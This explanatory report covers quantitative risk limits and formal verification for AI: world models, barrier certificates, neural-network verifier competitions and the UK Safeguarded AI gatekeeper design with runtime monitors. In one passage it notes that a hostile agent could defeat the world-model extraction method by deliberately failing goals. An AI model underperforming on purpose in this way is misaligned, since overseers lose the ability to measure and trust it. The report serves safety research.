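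*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of zero on whether its risk tolerance was fully quantitative. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum acceptable probability for that harm.

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act leave the same gap. Both require developers to address catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The laws specify the severity of harm (N on the societal risk curve) but not its acceptable frequency (F).

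Many developers also assess marginal risk, the risk their model adds relative to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. The choice of baseline can decide the result, since a developer that compares its model with an equally dangerous rival model will find a marginal risk near zero, however high the total risk is.

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the developers' wording into numbers. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. As a made-up example, suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success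 rate, the expected harm rises to $400 million, so AI adds $300 million a year.

The real inputs are far less certain. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They called their values for attack volumes and success rates illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a threshold based on how fast AI is improving instead of one based on expected harm.

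Even a perfect estimate of expected harm would not distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe. An expected harm of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand frauds of $1 million each, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a trillion-dollar disaster. A society might well accept the frauds but refuse to risk the disaster.

### The missing failure record

Critics can object that any acceptable probability set for an AI catastrophe is arbitrary, because there have been no such catastrophes to calibrate it against. Concorde's regulators started from an accident rate, and the FAA has kept their figures because aircraft designed under its rules have proved acceptably safe in service. AI has no comparable history, and getting one would mean waiting for the catastrophes that the limit is meant to prevent.

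It is still possible to choose ε despite this objection. ONR's objective of one accident with 100 or more deaths in 10 million years is far beyond what any record could confirm, but it still sets out how much risk people should tolerate. The missing record matters much more when someone has to show that a system meets the limit. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by combining failure data for individual components, but a neural network has no internal components with known failure rates.

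Regulators do not always insist on a number. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features instead. Under Part 53, the new US rules for reactors, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC then decides whether they are acceptable.

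Capability thresholds for AI resemble the FAA's exemption because both replace a probability nobody can calculate with something people can check. But investigators can study a failed evacuation and improve the equipment, while an AI catastrophe may leave no opportunity to correct the mistake.

### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a developer produces a proof that an AI system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster each year. The proof rests on assumptions, any of which could be false. The world model might omit something important, the specification might have a gap, or an engineer might install a different version of the system from the one in the proof. The overall probability of disaster is

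P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(argument wrong) × P(disaster | wrong)

Suppose a proof puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is. The risk from a mistake is then one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. To support an overall figure of about one in a billion, the chance of a mistake would have to be below one in ten million. A proof checker can provide that much confidence in the mathematics, but hardly in the description of the world that the proof relies on.

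The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on getting it right. If the chance of error were only one in 10,000, the second term would still be a thousand times the stated number.

In aviation, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis itself is uncertain. If experience indicates that the failure can occur, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient. ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, wants a second analysis by independent methods where the results are sensitive to the modelling assumptions.

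The AI developer would therefore barely reduce the risk by improving the proof from one in a billion to one in a trillion. Halving the chance of a mistake would roughly halve the risk, and so would a separate safeguard that stops half of the disasters when the argument fails. The one-in-a-billion figure remains useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions. But a regulator who wants to know the actual chance of disaster has to include the possibility that the argument is wrong, which in this example accounts for 99.99 percent of the total.

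## Modelling the world the system acts on

A guarantee about outcomes can be no more reliable than its world model, M. A verifier can examine a self-driving car's software alone to check that it never commands more than a certain steering angle. Checking that the car never hits a pedestrian also requires facts about how quickly the car stops on a wet road and where pedestrians might walk.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model predict what would happen after a given output from the AI system, in enough detail to express the specification. A rule about collisions needs positions and speeds but not the pedestrians' names. A coarser model makes verification easier, but it can also make the predictions worse. For example, a model that treats all road surfaces alike is simple but makes wrong predictions when it snows.

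The verifier's model can be separate from any model the AI uses, and it may be much simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are far simpler than a program that plays well. The comparison makes the task look a little easier than it is, because people invented the rules of chess but have no comparable set of rules for how pedestrians behave.

### Six levels of world model

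Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 on the same principle as specifications. For a self-driving car, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Kind of world model | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design | Developers train the car on recorded drives and hope that future roads will be similar |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network generates video of what would happen next |
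| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | The generator must give enough credence to the standard formula for braking distance |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have audited in full | Engineers check every cause of skidding that the model includes |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | A proof derives the braking model from the physics of tyres and roads |
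| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never commands the brake and the accelerator together, whatever happens outside |

The main change between levels 1 and 2 is the move to causal models. A simulator trained on recorded drives may learn that cars with their wipers on crash more often. This correlation helps predict crashes, but switching the wipers off would not make the car safer. Verification requires predicting what would happen if the system acted differently, and correlations alone are not enough for that. Zou (2026) adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that today's learned models usually leave out the operating limits and assumptions on which a safety claim depends. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, that convincing images may hide errors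 about causes and physics.

At level 4, "sound" means that the simple model allows for everything that could happen under the detailed physics, so a proof about the simple model also holds for the physics. Known physical theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, so the specification can also require the system to stay within those conditions. The obstacle is the enormous computation needed to build and verify such models.

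Level 5 suits only claims that don't depend on the outside world, even though it seems the strongest level. Nobody could prove at level 5 that the car never hits anyone, because in some possible world a pedestrian falls off a bridge in front of it. Designers can mix the levels, using strong models for the machinery and weaker ones for people.

### Building the model

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have written them for epidemics and particle collisions. Handwritten models have the clearest assumptions and limits. But nobody can model the world economy or a fragile ecosystem accurately enough by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to model such complicated systems.

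A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices. A program for a road junction might pick a random number of pedestrians, give each one a walking speed, and work out where everybody is a second later. Running it many times gives an estimate of how often a car would hit someone. Experts can also read the code and object to a particular line.

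Alternatively, designers can use Bayesian inference over theories, which Scientist AI also relies on to estimate harm. Exact inference requires scoring every possible theory, which usually takes far too much computation, so researchers approximate it. One method, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of candidate theories. As each observation comes in, it discards theories that predicted badly and copies those that predicted well. Another method trains a neural network, called a generative flow network, to propose theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Both approximations should improve with more computation. Designers can also combine them by having the network propose candidates and training it on those that sequential Monte Carlo keeps.

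### How well AI writes world models

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn short descriptions into formal models that set out the players, their possible actions and the probabilities of the outcomes. Nine of the descriptions were of simple games for which the researchers had written reference models, and each language model attempted each game three times. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Claude Opus 5's model of one bidding game had 101 states and included bids that the game did not allow.

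Some of these mismatches are harmless, because the scoring penalises differences in detail even when both ways of modelling a game are reasonable. The researchers also switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, and stronger language models are now available.

The direction of the errors matters more for a guarantee. If a world model includes too much, the verifier only rejects some safe actions, but if it leaves out a way for things to go wrong, the verifier may approve a dangerous one. In the games, the language models mostly added features. But in nine open-ended situations with problems such as scarce resources, four of the five mostly left features out, and their world models contained on average only 21 to 38 percent of the features the researchers expected.

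Djaffal and colleagues also tried naming the country where a situation took place. For one workplace case, Llama 3.3 70B produced a model with 8 states when the description named India and 16 when it named the United States. Since each language model made only one attempt per version, some of these differences may be due to chance. But the researchers' automated checklist of what a model should contain barely detected such changes, so a developer who relied on it would have missed them.

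### Leaving people's behaviour open

People are usually the hardest part of the world to model. An AI that could predict them accurately would itself be a general intelligence, and probably far too complicated for anyone to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as nondeterministic instead. The model sets out the actions a person might take without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system stays safe whichever one the person takes.

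Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van that may be hiding a pedestrian. After a delay of half a second, it brakes at 7 metres per second squared (the figures are made up). At a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/14 metres to stop. Under a model in which nobody steps out less than 15 metres ahead, the car can provably stop in time at up to about 41 kilometres per hour. If people may step out as close as 5 metres ahead, the limit falls to about 20. If they may step out at any distance, the car can't move at all.

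The proof doesn't require an estimate of how careless pedestrians are, but the 5-metre figure is still a claim about how people behave, and it needs to be justified. Allowing for a wider range of behaviour makes the guarantee more reliable but the car less useful.

This trade-off is much worse for a system that acts through people, such as a chatbot. Somebody might read its recipe for bread and use it to poison a neighbour. If the model allows for every conceivable reaction, the chatbot can't say anything. To rule some reactions out, designers need to know how people respond to what they read, which is the knowledge they were trying to do without. Software poses a similar problem, because if the model can't distinguish an attack from ordinary code, designers have to block both.

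### How small errors accumulate

Even a good model is sometimes wrong. Let ε now stand for the chance of a modelling error, rather than the acceptable probability of harm. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it has at most probability ε of being wrong. If a proof shows that the system satisfies S for n steps according to the model, then in the real world

P(the system satisfies S for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

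With ε at one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, this comes to 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The model's error rate would have to be about one in a million per step to guarantee 99 percent for those 17 minutes, and about 3 in 100 billion to guarantee it for a year of continuous operation.

The 37 percent is a lower limit, and the true figure may be much higher because many errors do no damage. A car that slightly misjudges a cyclist's speed will usually still pass safely. But the formula uses the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If designers know only that each step has an overall error chance of one in 10,000, with no limit on how the errors are related, the chances could add up to certainty over 10,000 steps, leaving no guarantee.

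Measuring ε is also a problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a learned model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, and the model wrongly classes one dangerous plan as safe. Engineers who test plans at random will find an error rate of one in 10,000. But if the dangerous plan is also the fastest, an AI that looks for the fastest plan will choose it every time.

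### The case against modelling the world

Critics of formal verification doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to guarantee safety against the worst dangers. They argue that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. For example, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. That check could rule out certain design errors, but it did not show that the landing would succeed or even that the hardware would work.

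The DNA synthesiser is a harder case. The critics argue that a model would have to simulate a new virus's effects on the human body over several years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, exceptionally simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a real body. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. AI might eventually do this work, but critics worry that an AI capable of it would already be dangerous.

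In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He thinks proving that synthesised DNA is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people spent the time working out which dangers concern them and why those might or might not arise.

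These objections are strongest against a guarantee that covers harm in general. For narrower guarantees, a crude model can be enough. Engineers design a bridge for a maximum load rather than predicting every lorry that will cross it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. A synthesiser's model could likewise treat any sequence that resembles part of a known pathogen as dangerous, without simulating a body. It would still miss a deadly sequence unlike any known one.

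### Three replies

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so poor knowledge leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works when designers know what they are unsure about, such as how much grip the road has, but not for things they never thought of. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model does not represent a hazard at all, adjusting its probabilities cannot add it. Designers could set aside some probability for "anything else", but they have no good way to calculate how much.

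Another reply is that an AI could only carry out a complicated plan for a catastrophe if it could predict the world well, so if AI can be that dangerous, good world models must be possible. A theorem from Google DeepMind now supports part of this argument. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, each with up to n sub-goals in sequence. Its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give this agent goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action has a given result, with an error of at most

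√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's choice is evidence about which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down P.

Suppose n is 101 and δ is 0.1. If an action has a 50 percent chance of some result, the estimate is off by at most about 7 percentage points. If the chance is one in a thousand, the error can be nearly five times as large as the probability itself, so the extracted model might give the result a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn about rare events, but those are often the events that a safety guarantee has to cover.

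The theorem assumes a finite world whose rules never change. It originally also assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both conditions. A hostile agent could still defeat the method by failing some goals on purpose, since the theorem covers only agents that do well at the goals they are given. An attacker also needs to understand just one route to a catastrophe, while the model behind a guarantee has to cover all of them. The reply therefore makes it plausible that accurate models can exist, but not that designers will have an adequate one before the dangerous AI arrives.

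Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and writing an assumption down lets other people object to it, as they can to a written specification, but it doesn't make the assumption true. If nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee an outcome, developers should stop promising that outcome, whichever method they use.

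### Checking the model while the system runs

Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use for signs of errors in the model. If a car's model assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared and the sensors measure 4 on an icy road, the proof no longer applies and a backup system should take over. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes causal models that describe the conditions for safe operation in a form that people can interpret and machines can verify, which would give a monitor specific conditions to check.

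The backup cannot always switch the system off, because a moving car still has to be steered and braked. It has to bring the car to a safe state, which requires its own world model with weaker assumptions, such as poor grip on every road. Even waiting can be difficult. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a humanoid robot carrying a heavy load may have to steady itself before it can safely stand still. They also want systems to act before the model has clearly failed. A car with a poor view of a junction could creep forward to see better, wait, or give up the turn.

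Suppose a monitor catches nine out of ten modelling errors in time and the backup always works. In the earlier example, the effective error rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per step, and the guarantee over 10,000 steps rises from 37 to about 90 percent.

Designers can also approve a system for a short period and verify it again before it continues. At the original error rate, the guarantee over 100 steps is 99 percent, and a shorter period is easier to verify. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the guarantee falls back to 37 percent unless the designers use what they observe in each period to correct the model for the next.

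All of this depends on getting a warning in time to act. A car can slow down when the road turns out to be icy, but if a DNA synthesiser's model is wrong about a strand, the first sign of the error may be an outbreak of disease long after the strand has left the machine.

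## Verifying the system against the specification

Once designers have a specification, S, and a world model, M, they have to show that the system satisfies S in the world that M describes. Song and colleagues call this verification, or checking that the developers built the system correctly, and distinguish it from validation, which is checking that they built the right system. AI has recently made some kinds of verification much easier, but validation is still about as hard as before.

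### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee. For a drone that must not hit a fence, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Kind of verification | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developers give no figure for the risk |
| 1–3 | Tests | Pilots try a few flights (1), fly a standard set that every drone has to pass (2), or fly in randomly generated winds (3) |
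| 4–5 | Automated search for failures | A program keeps changing the simulated wind to make the drone crash (4), and also looks inside the controller for parts that no flight has exercised (5) |
| 6–7 | Search that would cover everything if it ran forever | The program would eventually simulate every possible wind (6), starting with the most dangerous ones (7) |
| 8 | Search with a bound after a finite time | The program can stop after a week and report how much it has not covered |
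| 9–10 | Sound bound or proof | A proof shows that the chance of a crash is at most one in a million (9), and people can read and check it themselves (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. A level 7 search would eventually find every failure, but that could take longer than the age of the universe, and developers who stop it early don't know how much it has missed, as they would at level 8. Even at level 8, a small uncovered share of situations can still carry a large risk. For example, if 0.1 percent of winds remain uncovered, they could be the ones that occur in every storm.

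Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people can rely on the proof-checking program, which may need only a few hundred lines of code.

### How a barrier certificate works

A barrier certificate is one way to reach level 9. It is a function, B, that gives every state of the system a number, a little like a danger score. It has to meet four conditions:

1. B is never negative.
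2. B is at most a in every state where the system can start.
3. B is at least b in every unsafe state.
4. From any safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its value now.

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves as in condition 4 a supermartingale. If all four conditions hold, then

P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ a / b

Suppose the drone hovers 10 metres from the fence. Each second, it moves one metre towards the fence with probability 1/3 and one metre away with probability 2/3. Let x be the number of metres it has moved towards the fence so far, which is negative if it has moved away. The designers try B(x) = 2^x, which is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the fence. One second later, the average value of B is

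1/3 × 2^(x+1) + 2/3 × 2^(x−1) = 2^x

so B does not rise on average. At x = 3, for example, B is 8. It then goes up to 16 with probability 1/3 or down to 4 with probability 2/3, and the average is still 8. The chance that the drone ever hits the fence is therefore at most 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.1 percent.

To see why, suppose the drone stops for good if it reaches the fence. B starts at 1 and never rises on average, so its average stays at or below 1 however long the drone flies. If the drone had a 1 percent chance of reaching the fence, B would be 1,024 in that 1 percent of cases and at least 0 in the rest, so its average would be at least 10.24. That is above the limit of 1, so the chance can't be 1 percent. The same reasoning rules out any probability above 1 in 1,024.

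The designers had to check only a single step from each position, but the result covers flights of any length. To support the same figure by testing, they would need about 3,000 flights without a crash, and the result would apply only to flights as long as those tested.

Finding a good function is the hard part. B(x) = 1.5^x also meets the conditions, but it shows only that the risk is at most 1.7 percent. B(x) = 3^x would give a bound of 1 in 59,049, but it fails condition 4 because it rises by 22 percent a second on average. The designers could take suggestions from an AI they don't trust, as they could for any proof they can check.

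If a neural network steers the drone, the designers can train a second network to serve as B. A verifier then has to check the conditions in every state, which is much harder than the algebra above. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two sets of related problems that leave out the probabilities. In one set, the certificate has to show that a controlled system never leaves a safe region. Three tools solved all 12 problems, confirming six certificates and finding a counterexample to each of the other six. The other set concerns whether a small four-rotor drone stays stable. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool proved stability in any of them.

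These systems are tiny. Two to six numbers describe each state, and no network in either set has more than about 4,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the drone problems, another small network approximates the physics of flight, so the proofs apply to that approximation and not directly to a real drone.

### Three things to verify

A verifier can examine the neural network itself. One successful proof covers every input in some range, so the network can run without further checks as long as its inputs stay in that range. This is the most ambitious option, because the verifier must analyse a huge calculation that nobody designed to be easy to analyse.

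Alternatively, a verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. For example, it could check every route that an AI plans for the drone and reject any that passes too close to the fence. It doesn't matter how the AI came up with the route. But the check has to be fast enough to run every time, and the drone needs something safe to do when the verifier rejects a route.

Designers can also have AI write an ordinary program and a proof, so that the finished system contains no neural network. *Provably safe systems* recommends this approach. The AI has to produce the program, its specification and the proof, according to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for such programs. In the languages Dafny and Verus, automatic solvers do much of the proving and the programmer adds hints. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof from commands. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI this way to translate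 old software into a safer language, with a proof that the new version does the same thing as the old.

This approach works only for tasks that ordinary code can do. It suits a program that compares DNA orders with a list, but nobody has written a conventional program that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does. For a car that needs such a network, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting the proof between the parts. Engineers might prove that the car stops in time whenever the network reports a pedestrian at least 30 metres ahead. They would need separate evidence that the network reports pedestrians at that distance.

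### What neural-network verifiers can handle

Most of the best tools work by propagating bounds. Suppose someone wants to prove that small changes to a photograph of a cat never make a network call it a dog. The tool starts with a range of brightness for each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can take. If "dog" never has the highest score in the final range, the network will not call any photograph in the original range a dog.

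The calculated ranges are often too wide. For instance, if x lies between −1 and 1, a crude tool will put x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Better tools keep track of how the numbers are related. When the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and check each one, but the number of cases can double with every split.

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. The image changes in those problems range from altering a single pixel to altering every pixel slightly.

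Verification tools have improved on small networks. One set of problems uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of these problems originally took days to verify, and a few verification attempts never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. However, the verified properties concern only the advice that the networks give. Proving that the aircraft never collide would also require modeling the aircraft and their pilots.

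The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models but have fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5 percent of their properties within the limit of 100 seconds per property. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all of them. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly labeled everything safe might have scored just as well. ACT also received penalties for ten results on other problems.

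Even successful verification can give disappointing results. One image classifier, from a set trained to be easy to verify, correctly classified 57 percent of unaltered test images. The verifier could guarantee the right answer under small changes to every pixel for only 35 percent of the test images.

The part of the competition closest to chatbot safety was a set of 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences, such as users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. In each problem, a tool must determine whether every point in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right label. The best tools proved this for 418 problems and disproved it for 662. The 418 proofs don't cover the language model that turns sentences into points, which is far bigger than the classifier.

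Verifiers cannot yet handle whole language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10^47 inputs of length ten, so a verifier can't try them all. It needs a compact description of the inputs and a way to reason about many at once.

Researchers have begun to verify parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained bounds on the attention calculations in early layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied models with up to about two billion parameters, one layer at a time. They proved limits on how far a simplified copy of a layer, which researchers use to interpret the model, can differ from the original. Such a proof helps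 people judge an interpretation, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases, so even a better verifier could not prove that the model is robust to such changes.

### How cheap proofs have become

The outlook is much better for proofs about mathematics and ordinary code, which used to take experts a very long time. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that translating a one-page textbook proof into a form a computer can check takes days or even weeks. In early 2026, *VeriSoftBench*, a benchmark based on large Lean projects, still described the effort of writing proofs as a bottleneck for verified software.

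Dalrymple and colleagues proposed giving this work to an AI of the kind Szegedy described in 2020. It would know little about the outside world and could act only through a theorem prover, so it would have few opportunities to seek power. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised prover, trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. But general-purpose models were improving so quickly that by November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) predicted that many of the skills ARIA wanted would arrive without special funding.

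In 2026, AI began to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, and Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, yet the Lean community certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the mathematician James Maynard's observation that nobody fully understands the proof yet, so it reaches level 9 but not level 10.

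Benchmark results for verified code are less dramatic, partly because researchers often test small or older models. *ConVer* (2026) has a language model write contracts, which state what each part of a program requires and what it guarantees in return, and then runs an automatic verifier. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it verified 7 of 11 difficult programs. On another set of 24 programs, the main limit was the quality of the contracts.

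AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the neural-network competition, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

### What cheaper proofs leave unchanged

Alpöge and Claude already had a statement to prove, because mathematicians had long agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis and Lean's mathematical library contained a formal version of it. Their proof also didn't depend on measurements of the physical world. The designers of a DNA synthesiser, by contrast, have to decide what counts as helping someone make a pathogen, and they need to know which sequences can cause disease. A better theorem prover can't make that decision for them, and it can identify the disease-causing sequences only if somebody has already put the biology into M.

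This division of labour appears in tools such as Verus, which checks code against specifications that the user supplies (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). If S lists the wrong pathogens, an AI can write a program that meets S in full but still screens for the wrong ones.

Easier proofs help a little with the specification S and the world model M. Designers can verify a system against a more detailed M. They can also look for gaps in S by using a prover to check whether it permits particular events, such as a customer ordering a virus in three pieces. But people still have to think of that event and know whether the pieces would work when joined together.

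A proof that took experts years suggests that they also thought hard about the specification. If AI can produce proofs overnight, a certificate could become weaker evidence that anyone has done that thinking.

### How a valid proof can mislead

A proof can be correct but establish something trivial. Suppose designers prove that the synthesiser handles every order safely, but the proof assumes in one place that orders have fewer than 50 letters and in another that they have more than 100. The theorem is true but vacuous, because no order meets both conditions. Designers can catch this mistake by using the verifier to find a realistic order that satisfies all the assumptions.

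A proof's author can also replace the intended statement with an easier one or add an unproved assumption. The people who checked the Riemann proof tested for both, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and they confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first check required an existing trusted statement for comparison, which a new safety specification lacks.

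False assumptions about the world are harder to detect. In the drone example, suppose there is a wall right behind the starting point, and the drone stays put whenever it would have moved back into the wall. In any 10 seconds, there is at least a 1 in 59,049 chance that it moves towards the fence every second and crashes, so it is certain to hit the fence if it flies for long enough. The algebra in the earlier proof was correct, but it gave a risk of less than 0.1 percent because the model left out the wall.

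If the designers add the wall to the model, B fails condition 4 at the starting point, where its average rises from 1 to 4/3. They can still get a guarantee for a limited time by allowing B's average to rise by up to 1/3 each second. Over 100 seconds, the risk is then at most (1 + 100/3) / 1,024, or about 3.4 percent.

The Navier-Stokes result is an example of a correct proof about a model that differs from the real world. Under the equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite, which cannot happen in nature. Engineers can still use the equations to design aircraft, but a proof based on them can't be trusted in conditions where they no longer describe real fluids.

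The checker may be faulty too. In the neural-network competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner made one such mistake, on a set of problems that its own developers had proposed and that contained hidden counterexamples to catch unreliable tools. The tools do not have to produce a proof that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues want to require one eventually. Until then, anyone who relies on a positive result has to trust the whole tool.

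Lean users can be far more confident that a checked proof is correct. Several independent programs checked the Riemann proof, and two of them have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The programs worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

Finally, a proof about software may not hold on the physical machine that runs it. Many neural-network verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so the network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. Proofs about software also usually assume that a bit in memory keeps its value until the program changes it. But in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. If an attacker flips the bit that records whether an order has passed screening, the synthesiser could release a strand that its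 verified software was meant to block.

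## What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme tried and changed

Safeguarded AI is the main attempt to carry out this whole procedure, from writing a world model to running a verified system. ARIA launched the programme in 2024 with £59 million and David Dalrymple as director. It promised guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts and shifted the applications towards cybersecurity.

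### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, called the design a gatekeeper. It lets an AI system operate only once there is a proof that the system meets its specification. For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the workflow might go like this (the figure is made up):

1. Engineers describe the grid, and AI assistants help them turn the description into a formal world model, M, of demand, power stations, batteries and weather. They write the specification, S, in the same way, and experts audit both.
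2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a neural network that controls the grid and is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that this controller meets S, for example that it causes a blackout with a probability of at most one in a thousand per year. A simple, formally verified program checks the proof. If the controller fails, the counterexamples go back into its training.
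4. The controller runs the grid while a monitor compares the sensor readings with M. If verification fails during operation, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but is provably safe in more situations.

People need to trust only the proof checker, M and S, but S can easily go wrong. Dalrymple's example of S limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the AI is a grid's only controller, doing nothing causes a blackout, so it is a poor baseline, as it was for the synthesiser during an epidemic. The designers would have to compare the AI with the existing control system instead.

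### Three areas and a political aim

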